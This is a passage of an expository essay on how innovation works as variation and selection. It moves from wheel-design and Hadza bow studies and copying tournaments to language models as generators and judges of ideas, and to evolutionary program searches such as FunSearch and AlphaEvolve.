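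In the second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage by making one weight twice as heavy and asking for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom. Following the pattern was then worth about 4 pence per attempt, and nearly all of the benefit came in the first three generations. The best slow wheels are close to arrangements that never start rolling. A rough idea of which direction to go led people to the right region, but it didn't help them predict the effect of small changes, which they needed to do once there.

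People who watched the wheel did not earn more than those who saw only sliders in either experiment. Their first attempts were better chosen, but the others caught up by noticing which settings earned more. So, at least on this task, knowing that the problem was mechanical helped less than the Lyon team's emphasis on technical reasoning would suggest. Understanding seems to speed up the early part of a search greatly but to matter less as the design approaches its limit.

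### Bow-makers who cannot explain bows

Students adjusting an unfamiliar wheel for 20 minutes may be a poor guide to people who have made the same tool all their lives. The Hadza of northern Tanzania make powerful bows from local materials. More than 95 per cent of Hadza men own one, and boys start making them at about three. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They worked with the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who also worked with Derex on the Lille wheel experiment.

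According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), interviewers asked bow-makers whether an arrow would go faster, slower or no differently if one feature of the bow changed, such as how hard it was to draw or how far the string sat from the wood. The researchers compared the answers with what engineers and experimenters have found. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than any attempt to improve performance.

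These men had apparently not learned the mechanics from fifty years of making and using bows, with meat as the reward. That fits the idea that a community can keep a good design by copying it. But the men inherited the bow, so interviews with them can't show how much its inventors or improvers understood. The questions also tested what the men could put into words. A bow-maker who gives the wrong answer about string height may still feel that something is wrong when he draws the bow, and correct it.

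### Why copying works so well

In the wheel experiments, each student passed on their last two wheels, whether they were good or bad. Outside the laboratory, people mostly see what others have chosen to keep doing. A computer tournament showed how much difference this selection makes.

Rendell et al. (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered €10,000 to whoever could write the best rules for learning in a simulated world. The world contained 100 possible behaviours, most with small rewards and a few with large ones, and the rewards changed from time to time. In each round, a simulated individual could try a new behaviour at random and learn its exact reward, watch somebody else and learn that behaviour with some chance of error, or use a behaviour it already knew and collect the reward. Only the last option earned anything, so an individual gave up a possible reward in each round it spent learning.

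Individuals died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring, who inherited their rules. A set of rules scored well if many individuals were using it by the end. The organisers received 104 entries, mostly from academics. Some came from schoolchildren, and one of their teams finished tenth. The organisers ran every entry against every other, then put the best ten into a single contest.

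The winner and the runner-up learned almost entirely by watching others, although most entrants and the organisers had expected the best rules to mix copying with experiment. Copying did well even when errors were frequent and even though it was no quicker than experimenting. In the opening stage, however, 53 per cent of attempts to copy taught the copier nothing new, usually because the copier already knew the behaviour.

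Copying won because the individuals being copied had already done some of the filtering. An individual who knows several behaviours will use the best of them, so observers see that one and not the failures. Rewards in the simulation follow an exponential distribution, so if the average reward is 10, the better of two behaviours picked at random is worth 15 on average, the best of five about 23 and the best of ten about 29. Copying somebody who has tried five things is therefore worth more than twice as much as trying something new oneself. When the organisers changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this filtering, copying did poorly.

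The winning entry, called discountmachine, also allowed for the age of its information. If the environment changes often, a reward that somebody saw ten rounds ago may no longer be available. Its estimate of a behaviour's present value was

expected reward = w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i)

where w is the reward last seen, i is the number of rounds since then, p is the estimated chance per round that the reward has changed, and m is the average reward of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 30 when last seen, the average is 10, and p is 0.1. After one round the estimate is 28, and after ten rounds it is about 17. Alchian's firm that copies last year's most profitable rival ought to make a similar adjustment.

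The tournament also bears on the idea that innovations are copying errors. One kind of error gave the copier a random behaviour instead of the one it had watched. In populations made up only of pure copiers, these errors were the only source of new behaviour, and when Rendell et al. removed them, such populations could no longer keep their earnings high. The two leading entries still came first and second without errors when other entries were present to experiment.

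In this simulation, though, a copying error is as useful as a fresh attempt, because both produce a complete behaviour chosen at random from the same 100. In real life, somebody who misreads a soup recipe does not usually end up with a different working recipe. The tournament shows that errors can keep a population of imitators supplied with new ideas if they are as useful as fresh attempts. Rendell et al. left open how many real innovations come from copying errors.

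Entries that did best in competition tended to produce low average earnings when everybody used them. Copiers benefited from the experimenters' discoveries without spending time on experiments, so they spread, and the population had fewer new discoveries to draw on.

Some of the same researchers then asked whether improving a behaviour would help where finding new ones did not. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, with 51 entries and a €25,000 prize, which added a move that improved a known behaviour by one step. About ten steps added more to a behaviour's reward than the best unimproved behaviour earned, and anyone who copied an improved behaviour got all the steps at once.

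Improvement was therefore very valuable to the population, but it did not generally benefit the individual who did it, who earned nothing for ten rounds while a copier got the result in one. Entries that made improvements only under certain conditions did best while behaviours were still getting better. Once behaviours were highly refined, simple copiers did best. Miu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steadily improving culture is so rare among animals, even though many copy.

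People behave much like these programs when the rules allow it. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests in which contestants could see and reuse each other's code. Every entry after the first contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and only 3.8 per cent of entries had at least half their lines new. Half of all entries were more than 90 per cent similar to the current leader. Copying this heavily made sense because contestants could see who was in the lead, which people learning to hunt or cook often can't.

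### Whether larger groups do better

In the laboratory, researchers can test Henrich's prediction that a skill lasts longer in a larger group. They can vary the number of learners and keep everything else the same, which is impossible when they compare islands.

In 2013, Derex and three other researchers ran an experiment with a computer game in which groups of different sizes made virtual tools, one simple and one complex. Players in larger groups were better at preserving the tools, improved them more often and were more likely to keep making both kinds. This agrees with Henrich's prediction. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory methods, reports that designs accumulate improvements more readily in larger or partly connected groups.

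*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite in an experiment with paper planes. Participants could learn from one, two or four earlier makers. Those with more makers to learn from had access to better planes, as the model predicts, but planes flew further over the generations only when participants learned from a single maker. The analysis suggests that seeing several planes may have overloaded people's memory, making them worse at picking out and copying what mattered. Henrich's formula includes the benefit of having a more skilled teacher to copy, but not the effort of finding and studying that teacher.

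The paper-plane experiment also had participants who worked alone, and they improved about as much as the chains with one maker. The Lille wheel experiment had no such participants, so it cannot show that five students with five attempts each do better than one student with 25. It does show that the handovers did not undo the progress, even though new students often started with a wheel slower than the one they had just inherited.

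How a group's members are connected may matter as well as how many there are. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and computer-controlled players build virtual objects. Groups made more complex objects than anyone could make alone in the same time, and they did best when they were large but only partly connected. This is likely because people who can all see one another copy the same leader and stop exploring other possibilities. Partly separate groups can each develop something different and combine the results later.

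Derex and Boyd also found that people's reasoning played an important part in producing new objects. This differs from the result of the wheel experiment, probably because the wheel students were adjusting an existing object, while these players had to make new ones.

### What four sliders leave out

In the wheel experiments, the researchers had already chosen the wheel, its four movable weights and the goal of speed. The students only had to find a good arrangement among 20,736. Saral and colleagues point out that inventors also use old things for new purposes and combine parts from different fields, which may need more reasoning than small improvements. Högberg and colleagues argue that an experiment with no room for invention cannot test it.

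The students could not try replacing the wheel's thin axle with a thicker one, which would have moved the wheel further with each turn. By the standard formula for a rolling object, doubling the axle's thickness would have roughly halved the time the wheel took to reach the bottom, a much bigger improvement than any arrangement of the weights could have achieved. The computer only had sliders for the weights, so to think of a thicker axle, a student would have had to consider changes that the computer didn't offer.

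## Language models as sources of new ideas and as judges of them

The students in the wheel experiments could adjust only a few sliders, but a language model can suggest other kinds of changes. If asked how to make a wheel roll faster down a pair of rails, it can suggest a thicker axle, because people have written about axles. However, a model that learned by imitating human text may suggest only what people have already thought of.

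### What people had already filtered

Cooks mostly write down recipes that worked, publishers reject some of these, and readers pass on the ones they like. By the time a developer gathers the text, good recipes for lentil soup outnumber bad ones, so a model that learns to predict the text learns to produce something close to a good recipe. Its variants start from material that people have already filtered, unlike the burglar's guesses at the lock, which start from nothing. The winners of Rendell's tournament had the same advantage, because the individuals they copied had already dropped their worst behaviours.

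However, people also keep texts that amuse or flatter them, whether or not the advice works, so the text on the internet includes horoscopes and useless diets. It also leaves out most failures. A model may have trained on thousands of accounts of successful soups but very few of failed ones, which would give it less evidence than an experienced cook has about which changes ruin a soup.

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) described language models as "cultural technologies", like writing, print and libraries. They argued that these models pass on what people have already found out, while innovation needs contact with a changing world.

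### New uses for old objects

To test this, Yiu and colleagues asked people and models to solve everyday problems without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle with a ruler, a teapot or a stove instead of a compass. People associate a ruler with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, chose it 76 per cent of the time. An older OpenAI model chose it 9 per cent of the time, far below the 33 per cent that guessing would give, so the association with the ruler must have misled it. When asked only which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 did about as well as the adults.

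*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models given the children's observations as text struggled to identify them.

The gap on everyday objects soon narrowed. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote a harder version of the test. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 85 per cent on it when told to reason step by step, about the same as adults. Gjerde and colleagues saw the 2023 results as a sign of rapid progress, because a 2022 study had found only moderate ability in an earlier model.

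Models look less capable in a larger test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten of them 14,000 problems that required choosing an object and the exact part of it to use. On average they picked the right object 51 per cent of the time, but the right object and part only 19 per cent of the time. They did worst on the rarest uses. When they had to ask for descriptions of the objects one at a time, most looked at only a few before answering, and their scores fell sharply.

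These figures probably understate what the models can do. Qian and colleagues built the answer key with the help of a language model, and it may count only one of several sensible solutions as correct. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, beat OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 by 26 per cent to 18. That could mean strong reasoning doesn't help people or machines find unusual uses, or that GPT-5.2 found good answers the key left out. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

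The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* describes a study, led by researchers at the Université de Montréal, that tested verbal imagination by asking people and language models to list words as unrelated to one another as possible. The best models beat the average person but not the most creative people.

### A hundred answers and a handful of ideas

Trial and error needs candidates that differ, so the spread of a model's answers matters more than its best single answer. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured this spread in 12 models. They asked each model for uses for a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and collecting 100 answers per wording. A program then rated the originality of the ideas.

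The choice of model accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in originality, the wording of the question for 36 per cent, and asking the same model the same question again for only 11 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent came from wordings that suited some models better than others. With a perfect judge, the best answer from ten rewordings would be about 0.9 standard deviations above average, and the best from ten repeats about 0.5.

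But the 11 per cent understates how much single ideas vary. Each answer listed 48 ideas on average, and Haase and colleagues scored each list by its mean. An inventor needs only the best idea, and two lists with the same mean can have very different best ideas.

Models also differed in how often they repeated themselves. Google's Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64 per cent of its outputs, while 99.5 per cent of the ideas from OpenAI's GPT 5.1 were unique in wording. But the same idea can be worded differently, as in "grow basil in half a bottle" and "cut the bottle down to make a herb planter".

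Different models often give similar answers too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models open-ended questions, putting each question to each model 50 times. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own style. They report that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

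Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. The rest were spread across dozens of other comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, and did not form a second group. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that nobody had measured how varied people's answers are. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that prefers it may simply be imitating people faithfully. The researchers tried to collect answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

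Rewording the request helped somewhat. When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the classifiable answers to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

If a hundred answers contain only four different ideas, a filter has only four candidates. By the formula for picking the best of n, the best of four is about 1.0 standard deviation above average, compared with 2.5 for the best of a hundred. Because each answer takes little compute, a user can ask many times and still find unusual ideas. An idea that appears in one answer in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers, but choosing the most common answer would discard it.

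### Hiding the task from the model

If a full description of a problem leads every answer to the same familiar ideas, a vaguer description might produce more varied answers. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* with five models and 12 scientific tasks. They named their method after Campbell's theory. Each task is to write a program, which the researchers can run and score. One program ranks genes by how strongly their activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. Others plan a flight from Earth to Saturn or forecast the activity of 71,721 neurons in a zebrafish's brain.

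Each model first read a short context, searched the scientific literature in a field named in the prompt, and chose one paper with a mechanism worth borrowing. It then read the full task and wrote a program that used the mechanism. Xu and colleagues varied only the short context. For the gene task, the vaguest version described samples on a grid and features to rank by how organised they were, without mentioning genes or tissue. Each model made 112 proposals per task in each setting.

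Xu and colleagues scored the proposals with Simonton's formula, which multiplies originality, utility and surprise. For originality, a language model grouped the 112 proposals by idea. A proposal alone in its group scored 1, and a proposal in a group of ten scored about 0.5. Utility was the program's improvement on a standard baseline, as a share of the largest improvement any program achieved on that task. For surprise, which Xu and colleagues call non-obviousness, another language model judged how strongly existing knowledge suggested the idea would work.

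| What the model received | Creativity | Utility | Originality | Non-obviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited task details | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.955 | 0.713 |
| Full task, same prompt | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.926 | 0.609 |
| Full task, request for analogies | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.914 | 0.492 |
| Full task, request for papers from other fields | 0.369 | 0.531 | 0.871 | 0.263 |
| Full task, request for the most helpful papers | 0.117 | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.104 |

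The creativity and utility figures are averages for the top 1 per cent of proposals, or about one program in each batch of 112. The other two columns are averages over all proposals.

Hiding the details clearly made the proposals rarer and less obvious, but the evidence that it improved the best programs is much weaker. Utility rose from 0.524 to 0.571, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Creativity rose from 0.462 to 0.530, a gain of about one and a half standard errors. The same models did the same tasks in both settings, so comparing the results task by task might have given a firmer answer.

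The last row of the table shows how much the creativity score depends on rarity and surprise. When the models were asked only to find the most helpful papers, their best programs scored 0.530 for utility, slightly more than with the new prompt and the full task. Their creativity score was only 0.117, because their ideas were common and unsurprising. Compared with this ordinary request, hiding the task's details more than quadrupled creativity and raised utility by 8 per cent. The utility column is more relevant to someone who wants a good program and doesn't mind an obvious one.

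Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that more information makes proposals less original, but they assume that information pulls the proposals towards the same ideas. To conclude that the best proposal also gets worse, they must also assume that better ideas are less closely associated with the task. This may be true of a problem on which experts have already tried everything obvious, but it is false when an obvious good idea is still untried, for example if nobody has yet added lemon to lentil soup.

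Using a model to rate non-obviousness is also a weakness, because a model that chooses a paper without knowing the task is bound to produce odd pairings, and the judge may reward oddness. Xu and colleagues therefore asked five researchers with PhD-level expertise to rate 150 successful proposals without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.56. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the new method 3.64 and the request for analogies 2.97, so the advantage is not just a product of the model judge. But the researchers did not make the most important comparison, between limited and full details under the same prompt.

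One program for the gene task borrowed an inventive idea from chemistry. Chemists use a method called the nudged elastic band to find the easiest path a reaction can take from one state to another. The program lets a gene's activity spread through the tissue like heat until it is even. Random activity already follows the easiest path, but patterned activity follows a bent one, and the program scores the gene by the size of the bend. The program itself scored 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best published method.

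### A filter trained on earlier results

Running every program is slow, so Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to guess which ones were worth running. They used 40,733 proposals they had already tested on the 12 tasks. The model compared programs in the top 5 per cent with the others and learned to score the better ones higher. It did not have to predict exact results, because a screener that discards half the programs only needs to avoid discarding the best ones.

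The screener discarded half of 5,783 new proposals and kept 82 per cent of the top 5 per cent by utility, compared with the 50 per cent expected from discarding at random. If quality and scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to a filter accuracy of only about 0.4. Even a fairly poor filter can halve the number of tests if it only has to reject the weakest candidates.

Models without this training did worse, whether they scored programs, ranked lists of them or compared them in pairs. Showing them four similar programs and their results barely helped. However, each of the five untrained models judged programs it had written itself, so Xu and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gap comes from training and how much from weak judges.

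Xu and colleagues then added both of their methods to SimpleTES, an existing system in which language models propose, test and refine programs. With these additions, SimpleTES found better programs with fewer tests on all five tasks they tried. But the screener had learned from earlier results on the same tasks, an average of about 3,400 per task. A single run made 1,600 proposals, so skipping half the tests saved about 800. The screener therefore reduces the total number of tests only if people keep working on the same task or have the old results anyway. The researchers did not test whether it works on new tasks. The vaguer descriptions don't require earlier results, and they improved the final score on their own in the two tasks where each method was tried separately.

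### A loop that daydreams

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen proposed a way that a model might filter its own ideas without tests. Tens of millions of people had used language models, yet no model seemed to have made a breakthrough. Gwern suggested that this was because models cannot learn from experience once their weights are fixed, and think only when someone asks them something. People's minds, by contrast, wander, and occasionally two unrelated memories produce an idea.

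In Gwern's loop, a program picks two facts at random from a store and asks a language model for a surprising connection between them. It then prompts a model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where they can be combined with others, so the loop has variation, a filter and retention. The combinations are hard to exhaust, since a store of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs and each new idea adds 10,000 more. Gwern guessed that the loop could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, because nearly all the pairs produce nothing useful.

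It is no longer true that no model has made a breakthrough. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Xu and colleagues cite other work in which AI agents beat the best human solutions to problems in mathematics, optimisation and science. The Riemann proof came from months of expert-guided work on one problem, so a lack of idle daydreaming cannot have been what held models back there. Gwern's loop is meant for a different kind of discovery, finding connections that nobody would have thought to ask about.

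The weak point of the search is the critic. Suppose one pair in 10,000 yields a good idea, and the critic approves 90 per cent of good ideas and 1 per cent of bad ones. Out of 10,000 pairs, it will approve about 100 bad ideas and probably the one good one. More than 99 per cent of the saved ideas are then bad, and later rounds build on them. Gwern saw this danger, called the search "dangerously self-adversarial", and wondered whether outside judges should review ideas before the program saves them.

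Language models may be lenient judges of new ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested several models by having them grade the novelty of research ideas, given a summary of related work. None of them correctly gave any idea the lowest grade, "not novel".

A second critic would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would approve about one of the 100 bad ideas that the first approved, so nearly half of the ideas approved by both would be good. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would approve all 100.

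### When judging is easier than generating

Gwern's loop relies on good things often being easier to recognise than to produce. It is easier to laugh at a pun than to invent one. The 20-dial lock is almost impossible to open by guessing, but testing a combination takes a second.

An attempt to open a lock is easy to judge because the lock either opens or doesn't, and a pun is easy to judge because its whole point is to make the listener laugh. Judging a soup recipe without cooking it is harder, because the reader has to predict what diners will think, which takes much the same knowledge of flavour as writing the recipe. A cook who wrongly believes that cinnamon goes with leeks will write it into the recipe and approve of it when he reads the recipe over.

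Most inventions are more like the soup, but prediction can still be useful. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Five models predicted how much each change would alter the program's score, and the researchers then ran the programs. The best predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time. Its filter accuracy, the correlation between its predictions and the results, was 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the weakest, Moonshot's Kimi K3.

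If a judge with an accuracy of 0.70 picks the most promising of 100 ideas without running any, the expected quality of its choice is 1.76 standard deviations above average. Running ten ideas at random and keeping the best gives 1.54. Kimi K3's choice among 100 would be about as good as the best of three ideas run at random.

These figures probably overstate the models' ability. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, so that good and bad outcomes would be equally common. In a real search every idea is meant to help, and telling a slight improvement from a slight failure is harder. The tasks were also old public competitions, and people have discussed online what worked in them. A model may therefore have been recalling the results of past human trials, which would help less with a new problem. Even in these tests, accuracy varied widely. Claude Opus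 5.5 explained 94 per cent of the variation on one task and 39 per cent on another.

The study also suggests why Xu's untrained judges did badly. They included Kimi K3 and relatives of GLM-5.3, the two weakest predictors in Bansal's test. A stronger model might have screened the programs better without training.

Judges have more trouble when they see only a description of an idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that such a judge cannot tell a claim checked against the literature from an unchecked one. It may even prefer a description that omits an idea's debts to earlier work over one that includes them. In a blind test on 26 pairs, judges often could not tell a research idea that people had carried out from an untested one. This matters because polished ideas can still fail. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*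 (2026) notes that research ideas from language models frequently bring no improvement in practice. Its remedy, similar to Xu's, is to train the judge on the results of real experiments.

### Errors that judge and generator share

Bansal and colleagues found almost no sign that models favour their own ideas. A model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions. But this test compares the models with one another, so it cannot detect a mistake that all five make about the same idea.

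Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models agreed more if they came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were both accurate, so as models improve, their remaining errors are becoming more alike.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even when they spent more effort on each answer. Some of these may not be real errors, because the study counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from that of human raters, and the raters sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

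The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose that k judges each have an accuracy of ρ, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of c. If someone averages their scores, the accuracy of the average is

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)(c + (1 − c)/k))

Averaging the scores of ten judges, each with an accuracy of 0.6 and unrelated errors, gives an accuracy of 0.92. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average reaches only 0.71, and a thousand such judges would reach 0.73. This is because averaging removes the errors that judges make separately, but not the errors they share.

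One way to catch a judge's error without knowing the right answer is to ask it about a claim and then about the opposite claim. If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this kind of check fails when several models consistently give the same false answer, because their answers contain no contradictions, either within one model or between models.

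A language model trained on everything in print about flight in 1900 would probably have used Smeaton's figure for air pressure, which the Wright brothers later found to be wrong, both to design a wing and to judge the design. Ten such models would have agreed with one another. A few experimenters had already questioned the figure, so a judge told to look for doubts might have found them. But it could not have learned from the books alone who was right. The Wrights had to test a wing in a wind tunnel to find out.

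## Machine search with an automatic checker

The Wright brothers needed a wind tunnel because nobody could reliably calculate a wing's lift from published information. Some ideas are much easier to test. If an idea is a computer program, a computer can run it and measure the result. If it is a formula, a computer can often multiply it out to check whether it is right. A program that scores candidates like this is called a checker. A language model may wrongly predict that a piece of code will run fast, but a checker that times the code measures its actual speed.

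Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 and a more powerful successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. Both are evolutionary searches that pair language models with checkers. The language models generate variations, the checkers filter them, and a database of programs provides the retention that a chatbot ordinarily lacks.

### A population of programs

To set up AlphaEvolve, a person describes a problem in words, then writes a checker and a simple program that solves the problem badly. AlphaEvolve stores this program in its database and repeats a cycle. It draws some of the better programs from the database and puts them in a prompt with their scores and the description of the problem. A language model reads the prompt and rewrites part of the code. A computer runs the new program, and the checker scores it. If the program works and scores well, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database so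 later prompts can include it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports what AlphaEvolve has found in mathematics, describes the cycle as "a loop that mimics natural selection."

If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill up with near copies of one program, and the search could get stuck where no small change raises the score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project to speed up calculations on encrypted data, mentions two ways to prevent this. One is to evolve several separate populations, or "islands". The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by a feature such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each sort. A town that did this with soups would keep its best thick, thin and spicy soups even if diners much preferred the thick one, because a small change to one of the others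 might make it better still.

FunSearch ran a similar cycle on a smaller scale. It changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and its prompts contained little besides earlier solutions. Its best-known result concerns a puzzle related to the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and three cards make a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A player can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. Mathematicians ask the same question about imaginary decks with more features. With eight features, the deck has 6,561 cards, and the largest collection previously found without a set had 496. FunSearch produced a program that builds one with 512.

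FunSearch sampled its language model millions of times to get such results. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can rewrite files hundreds of lines long. Alexander Novikov and the other designers of AlphaEvolve report that it benefits from a larger language model, whereas FunSearch did not.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance to draw graphics or run a language model. The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, with some extra additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method can be applied to the blocks and then again within them. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a method with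 fewer multiplications that works on ordinary or complex numbers (which include the square root of −1) and also on blocks. AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that takes 48.

A large matrix can be divided into blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones, so the saving repeats at every level. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes 282 million multiplications with the old method and 255 million with the new one, about 10 per cent fewer. Both methods need extra additions, so a real program would gain less.

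A method of this kind is a list of 48 products. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and further weights determine how the products add up to the answer. The 2,304 weights must satisfy 4,096 equations exactly. Finding such weights is very hard, but a computer can check them in an instant, just as the burglar can quickly test a combination on the 20-dial lock.

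AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights, rather than having the language model guess them. The starting program was a standard one that begins with random weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error. The checker ran each new version from several random starts and recorded the smallest number of products it reached and how often it reached that number. Recording the frequency matters because the score then improves when a change makes success slightly more common, even if the change sets no record.

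The language model changed how the program picked its first weights, measured error and made adjustments. One resulting program took 15 successive changes. As with the worn lock, AlphaEvolve could find the changes one at a time and keep each one.

Novikov and colleagues ran the same search on 54 sizes of matrix. It beat the best known method on 14 of them, equalled it on 38 and fell short on two. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon found a method for 4×4 matrices that also takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers, so it can be used more widely. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that takes only 46, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a. This holds for numbers but not for matrix blocks, so the method can't be applied level by level to large matrices.

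### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system to see how much worse it does. Novikov and colleagues did this on two problems. One was the search for matrix methods, and the other was the kissing problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a ball in the middle. (In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known answer from 592 to 593.)

One version of the system removed evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time, so that no candidate could build on another. A second version left information about the specific problem out of the prompt, and a third used only a small language model. Each scored lower than the full system for the same amount of computing, as did versions that could not revise their own instructions or rewrite whole files.

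The first of these ablations removes retention, so the search loses its partial progress after every try. Removing context or the stronger model makes the variation worse, because the model proposes changes with less knowledge of what might work. Novikov and colleagues always left the checker in place, and without it the search would have had no basis for choosing which programs to keep.

Both problems suit evolution because a search program can improve in small steps, so the results don't show that evolution would help with a problem that needs one large insight. Each ablation also used only a few runs. Still, the results suggest that knowledge and trial and error both contribute, as in the example of the locksmith who knew 17 of the 20 dials.

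The approach does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that also uses islands and can run on open-weight models. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, though the comparison is loose because their computing budgets differed. With equal budgets, CodeEvolve did better than two other open systems on six of nine.

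### How far the comparison with biology goes

Luria and Delbrück's experiments with bacteria showed that mutations arise whether or not the organism needs them. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, gives its language model the problem, the best programs so far and their scores. The model has also learned a great deal about programming, so it tends to propose changes that a programmer would expect to help. Kronfeldner would say that the variation is coupled to the task. A random change to a program's text would usually stop it from running. Because its changes are informed, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, while a flask of bacteria goes through billions.

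The same knowledge also narrows the search. If a hundred answers from a language model contain only four different ideas, further rounds may only refine those four. Islands and MAP-Elites keep unusual programs in the database, but they can't supply an idea the model never generates.

In AlphaEvolve, a programmer decides what counts as fitness, and the standard stays the same from round to round. This helps because, as Campbell said, selection must be consistent. In nature nobody sets the standard, and it keeps changing, partly because an animal's predators and prey are evolving too. But all of an organism's weaknesses count at once, so a bird with better wings still dies if its bones are brittle. AlphaEvolve keeps a program with a good score in its database even if the program has serious flaws that the score doesn't measure.

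People therefore have to know exactly what they want, and often they don't at first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. In doing so, they were improving the checker by trial and error.

Failure also does much less damage in a program search than in biological evolution. A harmful mutation can kill the animal that carries it, and a species that accumulates too many can die out. A bad program uses up seconds of computing, or hours if the test is slow, and AlphaEvolve can always go back to an earlier one. It can therefore try changes that seem unlikely to work and keep weak programs in case they lead to better ones. However, it can only test things that a computer can calculate or simulate.

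In nature, whatever survives also produces the next generation, but AlphaEvolve's new programs come from a language model that stays the same however many good programs it writes. Its later proposals are better because its prompts contain better programs. Results from one problem don't help it with the next unless somebody puts them into the new prompt or uses them for further training.

### Computer systems

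Research on computer systems suits this kind of search because the usual question is whether one program runs faster or wastes less than another. In Google's data centres, for example, a machine whose memory is full can't accept another job even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines to reduce this waste. Google's engineers tested it in a simulator on past workloads and then put it into use. It recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity of Google's whole fleet. AlphaEvolve also made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by about 1 per cent.

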